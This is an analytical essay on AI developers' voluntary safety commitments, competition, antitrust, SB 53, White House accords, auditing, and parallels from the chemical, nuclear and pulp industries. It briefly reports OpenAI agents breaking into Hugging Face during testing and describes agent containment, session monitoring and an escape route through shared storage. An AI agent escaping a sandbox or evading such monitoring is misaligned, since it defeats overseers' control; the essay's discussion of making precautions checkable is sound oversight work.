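Suppose two careless developers have 10 million users each and do $1 of harm per user, or $20 million in total. One of them takes a precaution that prevents 80% of its harm, but a share *f* of its users move to the other. Total harm, in millions of dollars, is then

2(1 − *f*) + 10(1 + *f*) = 12 + 8*f*.

If no users move to the competitor, harm falls to $12 million. If half move, it falls to $16 million, and it returns to $20 million only if they all move. When the competitor is no more harmful than the careful firm used to be, losing users reduces the benefit of care but cannot make the total harm higher than before.

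The result changes if the competitor is more careless. If it did $1.50 of harm per user, total harm would start at $25 million and become 17 + 13*f* million dollars once the first developer was careful, where *f* is the share of that developer's users who move to the competitor. Harm would rise above $25 million if more than about 62% of them moved. A developer that uses this argument should therefore be able to say how many users it expects to lose and how much worse the competitor is. These figures leave out the users' benefits, and a competitor that grows may also do more harm per user.

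Anthropic also argues that a developer that falls behind may later have less influence on regulation and less access to advanced models for safety research. These are real disadvantages, but a leading company could use this argument to justify almost anything it wants to do. A company that makes the argument should therefore say what research it would lose and why it couldn't do that research with a slightly older model.

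Competition is a much better excuse for leaving out some precautions than others.

| Precaution taken by one firm | What competitors gain | Whether competition excuses leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating test environments and monitoring agents | Very little | No |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Nothing, and theft could help them catch up | No |
| Filters that refuse few legitimate requests | A few customers | Rarely |
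| Withholding a product that competitors already sell | Most of its customers | Sometimes, if the harm moves with them |
| Pausing training for many months | Time to catch up or take the lead | Possibly, if they are clearly less careful |

Most of the precautions described earlier belong in the first three rows. For instance, OpenAI could have isolated its tests better before the Hugging Face break-in without giving up any customers, though it might have lost some time.

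Pauses are harder to judge, but developers have shown that short ones are possible. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for its latest model from November to January. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), the company had also recently postponed the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters were not good enough, and had limited its staff's use of one model.

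Anthropic had gone public only 11 days earlier, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A one-day change in share price can have many causes, but investors evidently did not regard the delay as a disaster.

One developer's delay may not slow AI progress much. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that delaying one initial training run at Anthropic by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this was a slight underestimate. He expected other research to continue during the delay. The delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to make the model safer, which was the stated purpose of its CEO, Dario Amodei.

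Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones. Lifland estimated that continuing this as progress accelerated would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considered 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver has to stop because slowing down slightly is not enough.

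### How total risk can grow when each firm adds only a little

A developer may argue that releasing a dangerous model is acceptable because similar models already exist. The developer is then judging only the risk its model adds, often called marginal risk. Looking at marginal risk is a sensible way to predict the effect of one decision, but it works badly as a rule for a whole industry.

Suppose 100 criminals could each use either of two AI models to attack a hospital. Withdrawing only one model would prevent no attacks, because the criminals would use the other. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that its own model adds no risk, yet withdrawing both would prevent all 100 attacks.

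Risk can also build up gradually. If AI creates a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, a rule might let developers release any model that raises the existing risk by no more than a tenth. Under that rule, the yearly chance can reach 2.6% after 10 releases and nearly 11% after 25. Every release meets the rule because each developer treats the risk from earlier releases as given.

Anthropic has adopted some protection against this. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if the model adds little to the risk competitors have already created. If the industry's total risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on a comparison with competitors to justify continuing, it must publish that comparison, explain how it affected the decision and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must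 approve the report.

These rules let people see the argument, but they don't limit how much risk Anthropic may accept, and its own bodies approve the decision. A stricter developer could also estimate what would happen if every company followed the same rule. In the hospital example, A and B would then see that their rule permits 100 attacks, and A could offer to withdraw its model if B did the same.

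### Matching competitors

A matching clause is a firm's offer to be careful as long as its competitors are. In the first game, two firms that matched each other would both be careful and get −1 each. A matching firm facing a careless rival would become careless too and get −4, which is better than it would get by being careful alone.

The clause works only if the firms can see what their competitors are doing. Suppose a matching firm notices a careless rival in time with probability *q*. A rival that cheats gets −4 if the firm notices and 0 if it doesn't, so it can expect −4*q*. It gets −1 if it is careful, so cheating is the worse choice once *q* exceeds 25%. Even fairly weak checks would work in this example, but they would have to be better if cheating brought in more customers.

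Having more competitors makes matching harder. Anthropic's second commitment in the table requires strong evidence about every competitor with a highly capable model. If there were five, and each independently had an 80% chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all five would provide it would be about 33%. If every company waited for the others to go first, none would provide it.

The commitment to copy better safeguards avoids this problem, because a single careful competitor is enough to trigger it. But it is weaker in that Anthropic doesn't promise to delay a release while it catches up. The condition of similar cost could also limit copying, because a large developer might cheaply build a safeguard that a smaller one could not afford to match. The large developer could solve this by sharing its software.

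Companies may also copy one another without any formal clause, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He writes that after a few had done so, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy spread in a similar way, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopting broadly comparable frameworks within months.

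Amodei acknowledges that this influence is strongest for the leading company, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he considers even Anthropic's safety far from adequate. Competitors are also most likely to copy precautions that help a company recruit or sell, which competition discourages least.

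An industry standard can cover costlier precautions, particularly if customers, insurers or courts expect companies to meet it. A careless firm would then lose contracts or lawsuits, so it would profit less from being the only firm to skip precautions. But companies that write their own standard may settle on what the least careful member will accept. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) warned that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks from AI.

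### Limits for the whole industry

By September 2026, leaders of several of the largest AI companies supported some kind of slowdown, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Supporters of a slowdown disagree about what to limit.

Amodei is open to limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, but he prefers to block the training or use of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety, CyberScoop reported. He argues that this rewards developers for making models safer, since those with better safeguards can proceed sooner. He also suggested that a new law could let a federal agency decide when a pause is warranted. Lifland would rather limit computing power, partly because whether a model is safe enough is still so open to dispute. A computing limit is easier to check, but it slows careful and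 careless companies equally.

Amodei and Lifland agree more about a waiting period. Amodei suggests the law should forbid developers from using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for the first 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Since every American developer would have to wait, none would lose customers to another, but Chinese developers could still catch up. Lifland therefore thinks making the risk very small would probably require international agreement.

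### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay product releases could qualify. But in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that companies' parallel behaviour does not by itself show that they made an agreement. A developer that decides alone to delay a model, as Anthropic did in November, faces little risk under this part of the law, even if it hopes that others will follow.

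An agreement between competitors may break antitrust law even if they have a good safety reason for it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to discuss fees before a client chose an engineer. It argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and said that the association should take its argument to Congress.

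Safety standards have a better chance of surviving an antitrust challenge, since they can help customers and don't necessarily restrict competition. But companies may not use them to exclude a rival. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit filled a standards meeting with their supporters to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code. The Supreme Court refused to exempt them from antitrust law.

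Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, but a broad exemption could let large developers agree to delay products simply to reduce competition.

Without an antitrust exemption, developers can still publish safety research, release safeguards for others to copy and say publicly what they will do themselves. They can also lobby together for a law that limits all of them, because the Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that antitrust law does not forbid competitors from campaigning jointly for legislation. A private promise between two developers not to release a model before a certain date would be much riskier, and they should take legal advice before discussing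 one.

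## Committing to extra precautions and checking that they are kept

A developer's public promise to take extra precautions will influence competitors, customers and regulators only if they believe it. They have more reason to believe it if they can check whether the developer has kept the promise.

### Writing a promise that someone can check

A developer might promise to "take appropriate steps to contain our agents during testing". After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, the developer could argue that its steps had seemed appropriate at the time, which would be hard to disprove. To make the promise checkable, the developer has to settle six details in advance.

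| Part of the promise | Checkable version |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Any test in which an agent can run code while its safeguards against hacking are off |
| Measure | The test computers have no connection to the internet, and software stops the test if an agent tries to make one |
| Deadline | In place by 1 March 2027; staff review every stopped test within 24 hours |
| Responsible person | The head of security, who can cancel a test without the research team's approval |
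| Evidence | Logs that the developer keeps for two years, and an outside team that tries to break out every three months |
| Consequence | After a missed review or a successful breakout, all such tests stop until the outside team confirms a fix, and the developer publishes an account within 15 days |

A firm can test the wording of a promise by giving it and the evidence to two people outside the firm. If they could reasonably disagree about whether the firm kept the promise, the wording needs more detail.

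The trigger is often the hardest part to write. If it depends on a judgement, such as whether a model is "highly capable", the people who would have to act have a reason to decide that it isn't. An event that anyone can observe, such as switching off a safeguard, is harder to dispute. If the trigger has to be a test result, the firm should decide in advance what it will do when the result is unclear. Anthropic had done this before it released Claude Opus 4, so an inconclusive trial was enough to require stronger protections.

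An operator can write the same kind of promise on a smaller scale. Suppose a hospital's referral tool normally gets 2% of cases wrong. The hospital could promise that a nurse will check 50 randomly chosen referrals every Monday, and that the clinic manager will switch the tool off that day if the nurse finds three or more mistakes. Under this rule, the manager would switch off a normally working tool in about 8% of weeks. If the error rate rose to 10%, a single check would catch the change about 89% of the time. If the false alarms are too disruptive, the hospital can check more cases or raise the limit, but it should do so before seeing the results.

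However, detailed promises go out of date, and a firm can keep to the wording while defeating the purpose. In the developer's example, an agent with no internet connection might still escape through a storage system that the test computers share with the rest of the company. The developer can reduce these problems by stating the purpose of the promise and allowing itself to substitute another measure if the outside team agrees beforehand that it protects at least as well. It could also promise 60 days' public notice before weakening any commitment, so that outsiders have time to object.

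### When breaking a promise pays

If a firm would gain *g* by breaking a promise, outsiders would find out with probability *p*, and the firm would then lose *L*, a firm that cares only about money will keep the promise if

*pL* > *g*.

Better checking can reduce the penalty needed to make a developer keep a promise. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $6 million by skipping an outside test it had promised and releasing a product early. If outsiders had a 20% chance of finding out, the developer would have to stand to lose more than $30 million in fines, lost sales and lawsuits if caught to make skipping the test unprofitable. If they had a 90% chance, a loss of about $7 million would be enough.

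A firm can make its own promises harder to break. For example, it could give its largest customers a contractual right to a refund if it releases a product before the outside testers have reported. The customers would then have their own reason to ask for the report. The firm would have to be fairly sure that its testers would report on time, because delays would also cost it money.

### How a published framework becomes law

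SB 53's fines of up to $1 million per violation give a large developer's published framework legal force, although only California's attorney general can sue to collect them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a developer promised to review its agents' logs every day and missed 30 days, a court might count one violation or 30, so the maximum fine could be $1 million or $30 million.

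This rule gives developers a reason to promise less than they do. Suppose a developer releases 20 models and updates a year and intends to have outsiders test all of them, but each time has a 5% chance of failing to arrange it. If it promises to have every release tested, it has a 64% chance of breaking that promise at least once a year. It would probably never break a promise to have releases tested "where appropriate", even if it did exactly the same testing. But with the vaguer promise, the public learns less about what the developer does, and a new manager could cut the testing without breaking any commitment.

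The developer could also promise to test at least 18 of the 20 releases and to explain each exception publicly within 30 days. It would have only about an 8% chance of missing the target. This promise is less impressive than promising to test everything, but outsiders can check it and the developer can probably keep it.

The fine is small for a company of this size, so it is a poor excuse for vague wording, although lawyers may worry more about private lawsuits. The EU's Code of Practice also limits the problem. As Stelling and colleagues explain, developers that sign it must supply frameworks that meet specified criteria for managing risk, so they cannot avoid a difficult subject by leaving it out.

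Another response is to keep legally required and voluntary commitments in separate documents. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. This lets the company set ambitious goals without risking a fine whenever it falls short of one. But California may not be able to enforce a precaution that appears only in the voluntary policy, although SB 53's ban on misleading statements would still apply.

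A developer with two documents should therefore state which promises are in the enforceable one. It could also move each precaution into that document after the precaution has worked reliably for a year, so that the document gradually comes to reflect the company's practice.

A developer can change even an enforceable promise. SB 53 allows a developer to weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Outsiders may learn of a change after it has happened, so a voluntary promise of advance notice would be useful.

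### How companies kept their 2023 promises

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models and protecting the models' weights. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined how well all 16 had kept them.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from insiders. They then searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if these contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described.

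The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple did worst with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, were among the first to sign and took the top six places, with at least 60% each.

Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, where the average score was 17%. The 16 companies together earned 8 of 48 possible points on its three indicators, and 11 companies earned none.

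Such a low figure is hard to interpret. A company that scored zero may have broken its promise, or it may protect its weights well but keep its methods secret to avoid helping thieves. Wang and colleagues also note that this commitment made little sense for signatories that mostly don't develop models.

The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, because some companies might have taken the same precautions without them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show they have been met, suit each company's role in the industry, and be publicly verifiable. For example, six months after signing, each company could publish a report explaining what it has done and what it changed because of the commitment.

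### What developers' frameworks commit them to

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed how much developers had promised in the first place. They scored the frontier safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

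They also calculated what a developer would score if it copied the best practice any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion. Suppose one developer scores 80% for its internal audits and zero for its board's oversight, while another scores the reverse. Each averages 40%, but a developer that copied the first one's audits and the second one's oversight would score 80%. For the real frameworks, this "peer ceiling" was 54%, three times the median score.

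| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best of each |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Deciding who is responsible and who checks | 20% | 75% |

The largest gap is in the last row. This may be encouraging, because a company can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without waiting for a scientific advance. Yet seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero. Companies may find it harder to improve their risk analysis by copying one another, since even the best practices combined scored only 39%.

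Many of the promises would fail the test of showing them to two outsiders. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Some had also weakened commitments without recording or explaining the change, so outsiders can't tell whether they did it because they had learned something or because the promise was inconvenient.

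The scores depend partly on the study's criteria and weights, and other experts might have chosen different ones. Siméon Campos, one of the study's co-authors, also helped write the model framework on which the criteria are based. Practices from nuclear power, which has had decades to develop them, may be a demanding standard for a young industry. The peer ceiling is less open to this objection, because it compares developers with what their competitors have already accepted.

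Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that a company's practice may be better or worse than its documents suggest. Wang and colleagues scored OpenAI highest on the 2023 commitments, but its agents still broke into Hugging Face in 2026. That score may still have been correct, since the evidence for it ended in 2024 and did not cover that kind of test. But the break-in means that a customer should not treat a high score for published evidence as a measure of safety.

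Both sets of scores are also out of date. Anthropic's 34%, for example, describes a policy that the company has since rewritten. Anyone using the scores to compare developers in December 2026 would still have to read the current frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which Stelling and colleagues cite, covers more of what companies do outside their frameworks, but in less detail.

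### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, six companies made new promises to the White House in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. Trump signed the accord, as did Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

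Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company agreed to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
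2. An internal team to ensure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and to ensure that the company fixes any problems.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new legal requirement, but it leaves open that lawmakers could later turn the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding", and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

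The accord had no deadlines at first. In October, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force started work and told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December, the task force agreed deadlines with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

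| Deadline | What each company has promised | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards must be |
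| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is complying | Whether the meeting has to happen by then |

These deadlines make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, which had no system for monitoring compliance. On 1 January, anyone can ask each company to name its auditor. But a company could meet that deadline by signing a contract on 31 December and then withholding all material from the auditor until summer. The accord also sets no penalty for missing a date, although a company that does so risks embarrassment and the displeasure of an administration that can affect its business in many other ways.

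A developer could give the promises more force by copying them into its SB 53 framework. California could then fine the developer for dismissing its auditor or disbanding the internal team. Whether any of the six do this would be a good sign of how seriously they take the accord.

Supporters regard the accord as a beginning. Duball reports that Zuckerberg told reporters it "isn't the only thing we will ever do", and that Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety. Both lead companies that would have to comply with any stricter law that replaced the accord. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but noted that it left other questions unanswered. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally prefers self-regulation to government rules.

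Critics doubt that companies will restrain themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public suffers the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions.

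Pascal is probably right that the accord does little to make companies keep expensive precautions, since a company that drops one faces no penalty and may gain customers. The accord could do more for cheap precautions, such as an internal team and an auditor. These cost a large developer very little compared with a delayed release, and they may find faults that the company would want to fix anyway.

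### What an outside audit needs

In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, pointed out a gap in the third commitment. The accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could both keep their promise with audits of very different quality. Schellman sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from rules that favoured accredited firms, but the gap is easy to confirm from the accord's wording.

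An auditor needs access to evidence, including the developer's logs, staff and unreleased models, and has to choose for itself what to examine. Suppose a developer promises to monitor every agent session but fails to monitor 1% of them. An auditor who checks 100 sessions at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one failure, and one who checks 300 has a 95% chance. If the developer picks the 300 sessions, the auditor may find no failures because the developer could leave out the sessions it didn't monitor.

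The auditor also has to be free to report bad news. Desai recommends that auditors disclose their commercial relationships before they start, and warns that a firm that helped design a safeguard may not judge it objectively. An auditor that depends on a developer's fees may also be lenient with that developer, as private certifiers might be. The board committee in the fourth commitment could reduce this risk by hiring the auditor itself for a fixed term of several years and publishing its reasons if it ended the contract early.

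The standard that auditors apply is just as important. Under the accord, they assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides how the controls are meant to operate. A developer that plans to check one in every thousand agent sessions, and does so, passes even if the other 999 are dangerous. Auditors should therefore report separately on whether the developer followed its own rules and whether those rules are adequate for the risk. Experts will disagree more about adequacy than about whether the rules were followed, so auditors should name the criteria they used to judge it.

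Under the accord's four commitments, the auditors report to the board committee, and the company does not have to publish their reports. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full description of a weakness would help attackers. But a company could safely publish who did the audit, what they could and could not see, how serious their findings were and which problems remain. Desai also wants reports to state their limits, because a customer might mistake a favourable report on one safeguard for approval of the whole system.

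Good audits are expensive, and Desai warns that small developers may be unable to afford them. A small operator may not need a professional auditor. For example, two hospitals that use the same referral tool could check a sample of each other's cases every few months, although staff who expect to be checked in turn may be lenient.

### Signs that precautions exist only on paper

An auditor can learn a lot by testing whether people respond to a safeguard's alerts. Suppose a developer promises to investigate every alert about an escaping agent within 24 hours. The auditor could plant 20 fake alerts over a month without telling the monitoring team. Investigating 19 in time would mean the precaution works fairly well, while investigating only three would mean the developer has too few people to use its monitoring software.

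Budgets and calendars are also evidence of whether a company keeps its commitments. A company that claims to monitor all its agents should be able to show how much computing power and staff time the monitoring uses, and one that promises a test before every release should have the dates of each test and release. If the test reports are regularly dated after the releases, the tests are not affecting the decisions to release. A safeguard also has no effect on decisions if the person responsible for it has never had the authority to stop anything, or if nobody can say who that person is.

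Another warning sign is a gap between what staff report and what managers do. According to Duball, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in. An auditor can look for this gap by choosing ten internal warnings from the past year and asking what happened to each. Some warnings will be mistaken, and managers may have good reasons for rejecting them, but they should record those reasons.

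A firm may have good reasons to revise a threshold it has committed to, but its board should worry if the change comes shortly before a new model would have crossed the old one. Outsiders can check the timing if the firm keeps every version of its framework online with a dated list of changes.

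## What voluntary precaution achieved in other industries

AI developers have made most of their safety promises since 2023, too recently to show whether such promises prevent accidents. Chemical companies, nuclear plants and pulp mills have a much longer record, and researchers have compared what these firms promised with what they did.

### A chemical industry programme without penalties

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Many Americans blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share of the public with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices covering matters such as pollution, emergency planning and worker safety.

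Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. A company could have met the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". No outsider had to check a company's assessment, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

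In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether members polluted less as a result. They studied 3,606 American facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that facilities had to report to the government each year. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of product.

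Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. When King and Lenox used a stricter method that compared each company with itself over time, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant. The results are fairly good evidence that the programme did not make members improve faster, but weak evidence that it did harm.

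The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. A member could truthfully have reported large reductions since joining Responsible Care and credited the programme, but non-members were doing at least as well. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members improve by drawing public attention to them.

They attribute the disappointing result to membership making careful and careless companies look alike. A heavy polluter could join, benefit from the programme's reputation and change very little. However, the study measured emissions but not accidents or worker safety, where members may have done better. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

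The association later tightened the programme. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The trade magazine Chemical Processing later called the programme's mandatory compliance and auditing "remarkable". Outside auditors make it harder for a company to join in name only, but neither the magazine's praise nor King and Lenox's data, which end before these changes, shows whether pollution fell as a result.

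### Nuclear plants that inspected one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (NRC) had so many rules that companies concentrated on complying with them instead of thinking systematically about safety. The NRC's manual for inspectors was so long that many of them did not understand exactly what they were supposed to do.

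Nuclear plant operators responded to the Three Mile Island accident by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects each site with teams that include staff from other plants. A presentation at CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes these reviews as intrusive and says that they aim for excellence, not just compliance. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees traces how the industry transformed its safety standards and management after the accident, and considers its self-regulation a surprising success.

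INPO could put much stronger pressure on its members than the chemical association could. Trout (2024) reports in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that an insurer owned by the nuclear companies requires its customers to belong to INPO. INPO can also go to the regulator, the NRC. When one company ignored its warnings, INPO shared them with the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. King and Lenox mention a case in which the NRC ordered a shutdown after seeing INPO's assessment and doing its own inspection.

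The companies also had good reason to care about one another's plants. Another accident could have turned the public against all of them, and they would have had to share the cost of a large one. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, calls this arrangement a "suicide pact".

Rees's book is a case study of one industry. INPO inspected every American nuclear plant, so there were no similar plants outside it to compare them with. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out that the accident also led to more regulation and stricter enforcement, which may explain part of the improvement. Nuclear companies also competed less with one another than most businesses do, so they lost little by sharing what they learned.

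The regulator and INPO still work together, and jointly prepared the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). But an industry with a successful programme can argue that it needs less outside inspection. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary* describes an industry proposal to replace the regulator's engineering inspections with the companies' own assessments. The group warns that this could make plants look safer only because fewer people were looking for problems.

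### Why pulp mills polluted less than their permits allowed

Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton (2003), in *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance*, studied 14 pulp and paper mills in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, using interviews and 1998–99 data on water pollution. At the nine mills where they could compare pollution with legal limits, discharges of organic waste averaged 38% of what the permits allowed.

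Part of that margin may have been ordinary caution, since discharges vary and a mill that averaged 95% of its limit would often exceed it. But caution alone does not explain why some mills did so much better than others. The country they were in does not explain the difference either, since American mills faced tougher enforcement but were no cleaner on average.

Pressure from neighbours seems to have reduced pollution from mills. One mill in Washington State stood on the waterfront of a large city with active environmental groups. Its environmental manager met most of them two or three times a month and phoned them after spills. Another mill in the same state was the main employer in a small, remote town. It discharged nearly four times as much organic waste as the first, even after the researchers adjusted for its use of a dirtier process.

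*Social Licence and Environmental Protection* (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton) uses the term "social licence" for what a community demands of a company, and discusses its limits. A later study of trucking, *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009), concluded that this kind of pressure was not enough. One likely reason is that a small trucking company attracts far less attention than a pulp mill.

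Managers' attitudes mattered too. Before analysing the pollution data, Kagan and colleagues classified each mill by how strongly its managers seemed committed to protecting the environment. Mills with the most committed managers discharged an average of 1,288 kilograms of organic waste a day, compared with 3,607 kilograms at mills whose managers aimed mainly to comply with the law.

These figures do not prove that committed managers caused the difference. Mills whose parent companies had been more profitable in the early 1990s also tended to be cleaner later, perhaps because they could afford better equipment. With only 14 mills, the researchers could not separate the effects of money, attitudes and neighbours. The study also covered only mills that agreed to take part, and the worst polluters may be less willing to do so.

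Competition limited the precautions even a willing company could take. One mill invested $1 billion in new facilities and began making pulp without chlorine. Its paper cost more and was cream-coloured, so the mill lost money and went back to using some chlorine. Other mills saw it as a failed experiment.

The largest cuts in pollution came from expensive equipment that mills installed because of existing or upcoming rules. A mill that polluted far less than its permit allowed may have been preparing for a stricter limit, so comparing pollution with permit limits is a misleading way to measure what mills achieved voluntarily.

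### Cutting pollution to forestall a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled companies that take precautions to make a new law less likely. Campaigning for a law takes time and money, so people may not bother if companies have already dealt with most of the problem. In data on toxic emissions, the researchers found that companies cut pollution more where conservation groups had more members, which they used as a measure of the threat of regulation. Places with more conservationists may also have customers and employees who prefer cleaner companies, so the threat of regulation may not fully explain the cuts.

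Heading off a law can be good for the public, depending on what companies do instead. Suppose a law would prevent $10 million of harm and cost companies $4 million, and winning it would cost campaigners $3 million. The public would gain $7 million from campaigning, so a voluntary programme has to prevent slightly more than $7 million of harm (rounded to $7 million in the table) to make a campaign pointless.

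| | Harm prevented | Cost to companies | Cost of campaign | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | $10 million | $4 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Strong voluntary programme | $7 million | $2 million | – | $5 million |
| Weak programme that people think is strong | $2 million | $0.5 million | – | $1.5 million |

The strong programme is better for everyone than a campaign and a law, because it avoids the cost of the campaign and the most expensive precautions. The weak programme is worse for society, and it succeeds only because people overestimate it. Even the strong programme does too little, since spending another $2 million on precautions would prevent $3 million more harm. A company that does just enough to avoid a law may therefore still be taking too little care, and it may drop its precautions once the threat of a law has passed.

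Sometimes a stricter law is not a realistic alternative. Lyon and Maxwell (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that governments may turn to weak voluntary agreements when political opposition makes pollution taxes impossible. Such an agreement may be better than nothing, but companies deserve less credit for it if they helped to defeat the tax.

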